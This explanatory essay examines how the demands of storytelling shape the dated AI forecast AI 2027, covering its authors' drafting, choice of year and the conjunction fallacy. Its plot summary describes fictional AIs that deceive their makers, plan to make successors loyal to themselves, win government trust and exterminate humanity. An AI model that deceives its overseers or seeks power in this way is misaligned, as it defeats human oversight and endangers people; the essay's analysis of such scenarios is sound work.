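# How storytelling requirements shape the content of AI forecasts

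## What is a dated AI narrative, and what does a story require of it?

A dated AI narrative is a forecast about artificial intelligence told as a story. It describes a sequence of events, each given a month or a year, that runs from roughly the present to machines far more capable than today's. Most AI forecasts are instead survey answers, probabilities on a precisely worded question, or extrapolations from past measurements of computing power and test scores. The best-known narrative is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing the same team's next work in 2026, said that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance.

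Unlike a survey answer, a story needs characters who act, a climax, and an ending. A forecaster who writes a story must supply all three, even though the evidence may not be enough to support them.

### One date out of many

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how probable it is, that later events can support or contradict. A scenario describes one way things might go, and its author need not expect it to happen. For example, a general staff can work through an invasion it thinks unlikely in order to learn what it would need. *AI 2027* is both. It describes itself as a scenario and "one of many possible futures", but it also gives predictive accuracy as its goal and is meant to let readers check, years later, who was right.

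A forecaster can express uncertainty about an outcome with a probability distribution, which lists each possible outcome with its probability, adding up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year in which an AI first outperforms the best human programmers, with the final 45% spread thinly over several decades.

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
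| Probability | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Running total | 20% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%. They differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the breakthrough cannot happen before today but might be decades away. Reporting one is no more honest than reporting the other, but a story has to put the event in one particular year. A story that picks 2027 uses the most likely year and still has a four-in-five chance of being too early.

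*AI 2027* combines a most likely starting date with a roughly median speed of progress. In a November 2025 note, its authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely (modal) year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), and that their medians had been somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030. Alexander's announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". For the speed of progress during 2027, the authors used roughly their median guess, and thought that anything up to five times slower or faster was plausible. A reader who takes every month in the story as a central estimate will therefore think the authors' median dates were earlier than they were.

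### Annals, chronicle and narrative

In *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality* (1980), the theorist of history Hayden White compared three ways in which people have written down the past. The same three categories also work rather well for sorting AI forecasts.

Annals are a bare list of events in order of date. The Annals of Saint Gall, which cover part of the eighth century, record a hard winter in one year and a flood in another, leave 711 blank, and don't connect the entries. A chronicle is closer to a story. According to White, the chronicler often seems to want to tell one but typically fails, because the account follows its subject through time and then just stops. A full narrative has a plot and a conclusion. White argues that events don't supply that conclusion, since they are open-ended and carry no moral, and that historians impose a plot and an ending on them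 out of a wish to give them moral meaning.

This is disputable for history, where the record limits what a historian can do with it, but the part about endings is hard to deny for forecasts. A measured trend can support a claim about next year's chips, but it doesn't provide a story's ending, so when a forecast has one, its author added it.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a chronicle. It covers 2022 to 2026 year by year, including chatbots, online propaganda and chip shortages, and stops with people still unable to agree on whether chatbots have feelings. It lacks an ending partly by accident. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", and later explained that the unfinished 2027 draft had reached an AI takeover, which was difficult to write about.

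*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, is a full narrative, but its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". White expected any full narrative to have a moral, and they put theirs in the title. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The story still contains some prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's blog, America "makes only good choices" in it while everyone else behaves naturally, so the authors are advising one country and forecasting how the others would respond.

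*AI 2027* fits the scheme less neatly. It is a full narrative with two endings, but it also contains annals, a table that lists four milestones from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence that December. *AI 2027* states that it recommends neither ending. The plot, without the technical explanations, is as follows.

OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. China is short of chips and gathers its researchers and computing power around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has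 goals its makers did not intend, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence of this and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The government then sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. DeepCent is two months behind, and the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

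In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of the US government and then runs much of the economy and the military build-up. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, and their governments believe the agreement is a peace deal. Consensus-1 wipes out humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and shuts it down. The company then builds a series of systems, from Safer-1 to the superintelligent Safer-4 of April 2028, whose reasoning people can read at first. Meanwhile, the President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. Safer-4 makes a deal with China's AI, which is misaligned, and the two countries sign a treaty. By 2030, a bloodless coup has ended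 Communist Party rule in China and people are settling the solar system. The ending leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its control of the AIs.

### What a story asks of a forecaster

A full narrative of this sort has six craft requirements, and each asks something particular of the person making the forecast.

- A cast: the forecaster must reduce hundreds of companies, agencies and governments to a handful of actors that a reader can keep apart.
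- A viewpoint, the position from which the reader sees events: the forecaster must decide which rooms the reader may enter, and so which developments stay out of sight.
- Escalation: the forecaster must order events so that the stakes keep rising, which leaves little room for years in which nothing much happens.
- A turning point: the forecaster must find an event or decision after which the story can go only one of a few ways.
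- Closure: the forecaster must settle the questions that the story has raised, even if the evidence ran out some way back.
- Concrete detail: the forecaster must give names, numbers and dates to things that anyone knows only in outline.

A dated forecast can lack some of these six elements. *What 2026 Looks Like* has plenty of concrete detail, but hardly any characters, no turning point and no closure. *AI 2027* has all six, though its slowdown ending leaves one large question unsettled. Having all six is not by itself evidence of distortion, because arms races do escalate and small groups do sometimes make very important decisions. A storytelling requirement damages a forecast only if it makes the content differ from what the forecaster would otherwise have concluded.

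### How the story can change the content

In the *Poetics*, Aristotle advised poets to prefer a probable impossibility to an improbable possibility. An audience will accept an impossible event if the play makes it convincing, and will reject a possible one if the play does not. That rule works for drama, but a forecaster who followed it would predict convincing events that can't happen and leave out possible ones that seem unconvincing.

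The philosopher Nick Bostrom first stated the worry for futures of this kind in *Existential Risks* (2002), and called it good-story bias. He observed that much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. If films and novels shape their sense of what is realistic, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar, and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. His example of a dull future is sudden human extinction, with no warning and no successor civilisation, which might be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors. His remedy is to put more credence in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones.

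Bostrom's argument rests on a supposition. He took no measurements, and he described the existing data on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous. He thought that correcting for the bias might even raise the total probability of catastrophe, because some boring hypotheses are also disasters. Good-story bias is a reason to doubt the race ending's particular path, with its theft, leak and years of deception, but it doesn't settle whether the probability taken from that path should go to a quieter disaster or to no disaster.

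Bostrom argued that stories have already biased people's intuitions. *Good-Story Bias*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, which has a long interest in AI risk, describes a bias in how people make forecasts. They optimize predictions to sound good as stories, "when nature optimizes for no such thing". The two biases are separate, because a forecaster with sound intuitions might still distort a forecast while writing it to make the story work. There are three ways to do that.

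One requirement is to choose a single possibility among several. In *AI 2027*, the later agents reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. *AI 2027* grants that the first AIs to automate AI research may instead think in mostly faithful English, in which case misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It also acknowledges choosing one hypothesis about Agent-4's motives "in the spirit of concreteness required by this project". A single storyline requires such choices, and they do little harm to a reader who knows how likely the omitted branches are. They do harm when writers choose one possibility over an equally probable one because it makes a livelier story.

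A forecaster can also simplify a situation that everyone knows is complex. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain stands for whichever American company is ahead, with the others three to nine months behind. AI 2027 says this is to avoid singling out a real company, but the choice also affects the forecast. A decision inside one company can settle the future if that company is clearly ahead, but would settle much less if five companies were level.

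A forecaster can also add an event that the evidence did not suggest. Kokotajlo described something similar in 2021, when he wrote that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted. Such additions are plot claims, which forecast a particular act or event on which the story depends. Trend claims, which extend a measured series such as computing power or a benchmark score, leave less room for invention. AI 2027 describes its forecast as relying heavily on such trends for 2025 and 2026 and as much less grounded after that, so most of its additions probably come late in the story.

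Some plot claims, however, have support outside the story. AI 2027 backs the theft of Agent-2 with a separate security forecast and a technical account of how thieves could copy the weights from about 25 servers in under two hours. This is evidence for a theft of some kind, though hardly for one in February 2027 specifically. The 6–4 vote is harder to defend this way, because nothing about chips, benchmarks or espionage implies that a committee will split by two votes. Both endings open with a 6–4 vote, but with opposite results, and the vote's position in the text suggests that the plot needed it. Removing it would eliminate the fork in the story but keep the claim that a small group will make the decision with a rival close behind.

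## Where in the writing can the story change the forecast?

Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026) how *AI 2027* was written in *50*, the fiftieth episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, and Kokotajlo described the process in the journalist Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025). Lifland wrote most of a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined them around the middle of that year. The team threw out a complete version and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as labs, governments and AIs. It finished the draft that became *AI 2027* in December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it. Alexander, who had been volunteering since October, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, including the last one before publication in April 2025.

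The needs of the story could affect the forecast's content at any stage, because the team was writing a story from the start and worked on its supporting forecasts (of computing power, timelines, AI goals and so on) at the same time. Kokotajlo has said that edits went back and forth between the two for months. The New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), gives a simpler account, in which the group hones hundreds of predictions for nearly a year and then brings in Alexander to help turn them into a narrative. If it had happened that way, the story could have changed the forecast only at the end.

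### One period at a time

The *AI 2027* team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until it reached an ending, and says it wasn't aiming for any particular one. Working forwards makes that easier because a writer can decide what happens next without knowing how the story ends. But each period depends on the choices made in the one before. If the leading company is well ahead in 2026, every later chapter has to build on that lead. The writers can undo such choices by starting again from scratch, although they may well make the same ones again.

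Writing this way also requires a rule for choosing the next event, and always choosing the most likely one makes the story too calm. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. A story that followed the most likely outcome each month would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63%. Lifland and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem, and he thinks they probably should have included more crazy events than they did.

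That is a good reason to put some improbable events into a forecast, but not a way to choose which ones. Suppose the evidence supports a dozen possible shocks about equally. A leak to a newspaper is much easier to build a chapter around than a long outage at a chip factory, and a writer could choose the leak for that reason without noticing. Lifland told Filan that the team never worked out in much detail what it was optimising for, so its stated method doesn't rule this out. He also said that every wild event gives critics something to attack, which is a reason to leave such events out, so we can't assume that the writers erred towards excitement.

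The authors have explained how they chose some of the content. They didn't know what goals an advanced AI would have, so they listed hypotheses and put the one they thought most likely into the story. In it, the AIs come to value knowledge, influence and other things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Such a low probability for a central plot element isn't a sign of distortion, because the most likely item on a long list can easily have a probability of 15%. The forecast of computing power, most of which dates from early 2024, also went into the scenario more or less directly.

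The political predictions had less evidence behind them. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people at Washington think tanks and in Congress what they expected to happen, and that nobody knew. The story has Vance winning the 2028 presidential election because the authors "just picked the best guess". Kokotajlo also thought that an earlier draft had California's SB 1047, a bill on AI safety, becoming law. The bill failed in 2024, and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI. So the authors did revise the story when the facts changed, at least when they could remove an event without changing much else.

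### Games and reviewers

When the drafting reached what Kokotajlo called "the really crazy parts" of 2027, the team would stop, run tabletop exercises, and use them as inspiration for how to continue. The team considered using the events of one game as its plot but decided to write its own. In another game, the players had their AIs build a reliable lie detector. The president used it to test officials for loyalty, and a coup and a counter-coup followed.

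A game can show forecasters a possibility they had missed, as this one did, but it probably has its own bias toward dramatic events. Players want something to do, and it is boring to play a government that reacts slowly and mostly waits, as many real governments would. Afterward, the writers are more likely to remember the games with coups. The authors' accounts don't include a count of how many of the 25 games involved a theft of model weights, a leak or a decision to slow down, which would help show whether the plot resembles the typical game or the most memorable one. Even with that count, the games would mostly be evidence about how people play them.

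Reviewers could also make the forecast better or worse. A congressional staffer can improve it by pointing out that a committee doesn't have the power the story gives it. But reviewers also object to events that merely sound implausible, and a writer who wants to be believed may cut one of these even though it is probable. The team spent a couple of months working through the comments but has said little about which events changed as a result, so there is hardly any evidence that the reviews improved or harmed the forecast.

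### Why the year stayed at 2027

The clearest admitted case of the story changing the forecast concerns the date. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland reconstructed his and Kokotajlo's past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. The table lists them alongside the stages of the writing.

| Date | Stage of the writing | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
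|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Larsen joins | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | Full draft goes to reviewers | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | Revision and rewriting | 2028 | (no new figure) |
| April 2025 | Publication | 2028 | 2031 |

*AI 2027* took its year from Kokotajlo's median, which was 2027 when the project started. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. He could announce the new median in one sentence online, but changing the story was harder. By Kokotajlo's estimate, it took five people more than half a year of roughly full-time work, and the months given for its thefts, votes and model releases depend on one another.

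Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo has similarly said that they considered moving everything back by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time without really changing the implications. He added that they would have rewritten the story if their modelling had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. Lifland told Filan that the speed of progress during 2027 was just as hard to change. Making it twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting, whereas the team could adjust the computing figures without changing the plot.

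The story kept the same year throughout, although that year was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began and his mode when it ended. A forecaster who chooses the summary statistic after the date can, to some extent, keep a date that the evidence has moved away from. The need for concrete detail, rather than suspense, kept the year in place here. A story with events in every month takes a lot of work to revise, so late evidence tends to end up in a footnote.

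The distortion was one year relative to Kokotajlo's own view and larger relative to those of his co-authors. Alexander disclosed the one-year gap on the day of publication. Lifland's median was 2031, and Alexander wrote that he and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI develops faster in it than in about four out of five possible futures.

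One co-author's account explains much of that second gap. They said the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. So Lifland wrote most of a first draft about 2027 when his own median was 2038. The same co-author thought in hindsight that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views. They had also given some weight to how important it was to tell people that things could get crazy very soon, but were not sure this had made the difference. This is almost the only sign, and a faint one, of a persuasive motive in the authors' accounts of the date.

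Lifland's median also moved seven years closer to the story's date while he was working on it. He attributes this partly to early results from the team's timelines model and to AI systems scoring higher on a research benchmark than he had expected. In explaining the mid-2024 shift, he also mentions spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Writing the story may have made its date seem more natural to him, but we can't tell from his record whether it did, because the evidence was pushing him the same way.

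*AI 2027* told readers from the start that its authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, though not very prominently. The statement was in the first footnote of the original web page, which is quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Kokotajlo was inconsistent in interviews. Just before publication, he told the Times that AIs would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", but he told its columnist Ross Douthat that his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027".

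The note the team added to the site in November 2025 didn't prevent every misunderstanding. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers had compared the old mode, 2027, with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 since publication, so counting from 2027 overstated the delay by a year.

### A title with a year in it

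The team ran a survey to choose the title. One member later reported ranking "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. Kokotajlo liked "What 2027 Looks Like" because the project had grown out of his 2021 piece, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Discussions before the survey had convinced at least one member that the title should be short and contain "27". The web address proposed for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

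Brevity and a link to an earlier success are normal reasons to choose a title, but they have nothing to do with probability. Most people who have heard of *AI 2027* know only the forecast's title.

The choice of title came up again in December 2025, in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote that the forecast's title had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for the sake of "pretending to be a prophet". He hadn't objected at the time because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect. A member of the team replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had objected, and Yudkowsky accepted that keeping quiet might have been a mistake.

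Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, partly so that they can stand corrected if it doesn't arrive. Another commenter doubted that the year in the title mattered much, arguing that nobody will criticize the title if AI has made dramatic progress by the end of 2027, and that calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have prevented criticism if it hasn't.

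The exchange was about the authors' credibility, and nobody in it argued that the title had changed the events in the story. The title could have done so indirectly, because moving the story to 2028 would have meant renaming it. That depends on when the team chose the title. If they chose it after February 2025, the lead author's median was already later than the year in the title.

### Was only the style rewritten?

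Kokotajlo answers the suspicion that the story shaped the forecast by saying that the team settled the events first and Alexander then changed how they read. He told Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because it is written to entertain or to prove a point. He said the events in *AI 2027* were instead "our best guess as to what would actually happen", which Alexander's rewrites made more entertaining. Lifland had told the Times the same thing: "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging."

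There is some support for this. In a joint interview with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Alexander recalled that the *AI 2027* scenario was "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it. Any events already in the spreadsheet can't have come from his later rewriting. He has also said that he can't take credit for the forecast, and the foreword likewise attributes the fun parts to him and the boring parts to the rest of the team.

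Style and content are hard to separate in a story. On the podcast, Alexander said in fiction-writing terms that showing events month by month was meant to make the outcome "feel earned". That requires showing the reader what led to the outcome, and each step is a further claim about the world. Single words can add claims too. During the October 2027 crisis in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's chief executive "feigns neutrality" before proposing a compromise. "Stays neutral" would be duller, but it would also change the claim about the motives of one of the most powerful people in the story. Alexander may have had nothing to do with that phrase, but rewriting for engagement involves many similar choices.

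The defence also covers only the last stage of the work. The Times reporter shared Bostrom's worry that boring outcomes get neglected, and gave the example of AI that is generally well behaved and causes little trouble. If a team left out such an outcome, it would do so while drafting, and a writer who later polished the prose without changing its content would preserve the omission.

Lifland's account to Filan of what "best guess" means is more qualified than Kokotajlo's. On the most important questions, including misalignment and the government's involvement, the authors tried to say what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. "Best guess" is therefore a fair description of the story's broad outline, but a much weaker defence of a particular leak or vote, since the authors may have had no strong opinion about those until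 they needed one for the story.

### What evidence would separate style from content

Showing that a storytelling requirement changed a claim requires knowing what the authors believed about it apart from the story, and why the text differs from that belief. Both are public for the year 2027, but neither is public for most of the other events.

The authors' memories are a limited guide to where the story changed the forecast. When Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to work out how their supporting forecasts had influenced the scenario, they couldn't tell how much the modelling had changed how fast AI passes its milestones after the superhuman coder. They thought an early, crude model might have made a significant difference, but they weren't sure. If they can't remember how a model affected their story, they are unlikely to remember every time they replaced a duller event with a livelier one.

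Comparing drafts would better show whether the rewriting changed the forecast. For example, if OpenBrain's safety memo stayed inside the company in the last draft before Alexander's first rewrite but leaked to the *New York Times* in the next, and no new evidence had appeared in between, the rewrite would be the most likely cause. If the leak was already there, Alexander didn't introduce it, though the original drafters might still have added it to advance the plot. Drafts to compare do exist, since Habryka has mentioned Google Docs comments and "like 10 different versions", but the team has apparently not released them.

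Probabilities for individual events would also test the drafting. The authors would have to say how likely they thought each event and its alternatives were. Choosing a leak was reasonable if they gave it 15% and each of the other ways for the public to find out 5%. But if they gave the leak 5% and a routine congressional briefing 30%, they chose it for some reason other than likelihood. They have published probabilities for the dates of the main AI milestones, and a separate document compares hypotheses about AI goals, but they haven't done the same for the events of the October crisis. Asking for these probabilities now would be less useful, because the authors have spent well over a year defending the story.

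Independent forecasts of the same events, made by people who hadn't read the story, would show whether the authors' own beliefs were unusual. Something like this exists for the arrival of AGI. Alexander said on the podcast that the estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was 2030, compared with 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2027 for the story. That difference alone proves little, because the authors may know more than the crowd or be wrong in good faith. Close agreement on chips and benchmark scores combined with wide disagreement on the theft, the leak and the vote would be more telling. Testing for that would require forecasts of those three events from before April 2025, but hardly anyone was being asked about the vote because the committee didn't exist.

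## Why does a detailed storyline seem likelier than it is?

Each event added to a story makes the whole story less probable, but often more convincing. Readers could therefore put too much confidence in an AI narrative with dated events, even if its writers chose every event because they thought it likely and never for the sake of the plot.

### The odds against ten likely events

A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true, and it can never be more probable than any one of them. Suppose a story has ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. For the first three it is about 51%, and for all ten it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Someone who would bet on each step in turn should still expect the whole story to fail about nine times in ten. Even if each step has a 95% chance, ten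 events have only a 60% chance of all happening, and twenty have a 36% chance.

An improbable story can have a probable outcome, because other stories may end the same way. If a hundred mutually exclusive stories end in an AI takeover, and each has a probability of 0.3%, then the probability of a takeover is at least 30%. Nobody expects *AI 2027* to come true in every detail, so the low probability of the whole story is a weak objection to it. A more serious concern is that the detail distorts readers' estimates of how likely the outcome is or when it will happen.

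### How likely steps can give an early date

Suppose a technology has to pass through three independent stages. Each stage's length follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of one year and a sigma, or spread, of 1. About two-thirds of the time, a stage takes between four and a half months and 2.7 years. The distribution is lopsided because a stage can take much longer than that but can't take less than zero time.

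The mode of this distribution is e^(−1), or about 0.37 years. A storyteller who gives each stage its most likely length therefore gets a total of 3 × 0.37, or about 1.1 years. But the median of the total is just under 4 years, and the three stages take less than 1.1 years only about 2% of the time. Adding the three medians gives 3 years, which is still too short, because a slow stage can add far more time than a fast one can save.

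The size of the gap depends on the assumptions.

| Three stages, each with a median of one year | Sum of the modes | Median of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, sigma 1 | 1.1 years | just under 4 years |
| Always fast or slow together, sigma 1 | 1.1 years | 3 years |
| Independent, sigma 0.3 | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |

The gap shrinks somewhat if a shared cause makes all the stages fast or slow together, and nearly disappears if the forecaster knows fairly well how long each stage will take. So the gap is a small problem for a forecast of next year's chips but a large one for a forecast of how AI will get from writing code to running a research programme.

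This example illustrates a risk, not how the *AI 2027* date was chosen. *AI 2027* took its date from Kokotajlo's median for AGI rather than from adding up the most likely lengths of stages.

### The smooth path

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related criticism in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. MIRI has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and Harms admired the scenario and thought its "race" ending realistic. He said the team had built it by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. He thought this method invited the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because the plan leaves out whatever might go wrong. He called the resulting path "unrealistically smooth" and expected wild turns of some kind over the following 30 months, perhaps a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack, extreme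 tariffs on AI chips, or the discovery that an important chief executive was a criminal.

Harms saw that the writers couldn't fix this by adding a few shocks. Including a war and a scandal would make the story's weirdness more realistic, but its details would be less so, because that particular war and scandal probably won't happen.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, yet nearly every real run contains dozens of tails. Similarly, a story made of the most likely steps may be more probable than any other story of the same length and still be unlike almost everything that could happen.

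Harms distinguished a modal narrative from a median one. In the modal narrative, which is more likely than any other single story, humans lose control at the end of 2027. In the median narrative, shocks cause the usual amount of delay, and humans lose control around 2030 or 2031. He pointed to the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, whose distributions for the arrival of AGI both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. His own modal date for humans losing control was 2028, so allowing for more chaos moved his most likely date by only about a year.

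The criticism assumes that shocks delay progress more than they speed it up. Harms argued that a hardware breakthrough can't speed things up as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation can slow them down. The *AI 2027* team's own range for the speed of progress in 2027, up to five times faster or slower, supports his argument. A year's progress would finish less than ten months early at five times the speed, but four years late at a fifth of the speed.

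His account of the method is a bit too simple, because the team tried to avoid always choosing the most likely event. But Lifland largely agrees with him that the published path is too smooth. Harms predicted that people would look back and think the scenario had been too fast, and he wished the team had put its warning about this somewhere more visible than a footnote.

### Forecasters in Istanbul

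Each added detail makes a storyline less likely, and a careful reader could correct for this. But psychologists have found that people often do the opposite and treat added detail as a reason for more confidence.

The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension, because the suspension is one of them. Yet the average estimate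 was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.

Other questions produced smaller effects in the same direction. Forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but put the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected the gap was narrower because anyone who thinks about a large fall in consumption will think of high prices anyway. If they were right, a story raises an outcome's apparent probability most when it supplies a cause readers wouldn't have thought of themselves. The theft of a model's weights is probably such a cause for most readers of *AI 2027*.

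Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break in relations would be if there were an invasion than to judge how likely both events are together. The first probability is much higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. Answers to a question about heart attacks support the idea that the causal link matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different man, whose age had nothing to do with the heart attack.

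The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question and so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a real way that relations could break down, which the others had overlooked. In that case, the estimate of 0.14% was the worse one. The experiment can't show which group was more accurate. This defence is weaker for the heart-attack question, because each student saw both statements and still chose the impossible answer.

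A story can give readers good reason to think its outcome more likely. Kokotajlo gave an example in *forecasts vs. fiction*. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that once one company pulls ahead, the others have a reason to call for regulation. Someone who hadn't thought of that should now think such calls more likely. But the calls, the regulation and a particular date for both can't together be more likely than the calls alone.

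### Where the effect shrinks

The strength of the conjunction effect depends on how the question is asked. Most later work concerns a fictional woman called Linda, whose personality sketch makes her sound like a feminist. People tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Some psychologists, including Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, suspected that the wording caused the effect, since "probable" and "and" have several everyday meanings. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) recounts that the effect disappeared when the same people answered both questions in this form.

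Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2001 study with 1,032 participants, each of whom saw only one version. The effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James. They found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes the effect. FORRT, an open-science organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

These studies used character sketches, not forecasts, so they don't confirm or refute the Istanbul figures. But they suggest that people make fewer mistakes when they count cases and compare the long version directly with the short one. Someone who estimates in how many of a hundred futures China steals the weights, and in how many it steals them in February 2027, is unlikely to give a larger number for the second, but people reading a continuous story rarely think to make that comparison.

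### When experts imagine scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, found a related error among people who worked through scenarios themselves. He had experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop, as scenario consultants recommend. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

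That total can't be justified even if the experts learned something from the scenarios, because an expert who raises the probability of one outcome has to lower the others. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so the exercise made them less accurate. Tetlock explained that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and that people who follow one plotline closely find it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

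Foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. In Tetlock's terms, foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, while hedgehogs explain most things by one big theory. Foxes generally forecast better, but in their own field they could invent a convincing path to almost any outcome, while hedgehogs dismissed the stranger paths out of hand. AI forecasters who know the field well and pride themselves on being open-minded should probably worry about this more than outsiders.

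Tetlock's experts at least imagined several futures, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* spends perhaps an hour on one storyline that splits into two endings. Suppose this reader starts with a 20% probability of an AI takeover by 2030 and an 80% probability of everything else. The story might raise the first estimate to 35% while the second stays at 80%, because nobody has asked the reader about it. The two estimates would then add up to 115%, and nothing in the story would reveal the mistake.

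### Does imagining an outcome raise the imaginer's own estimate?

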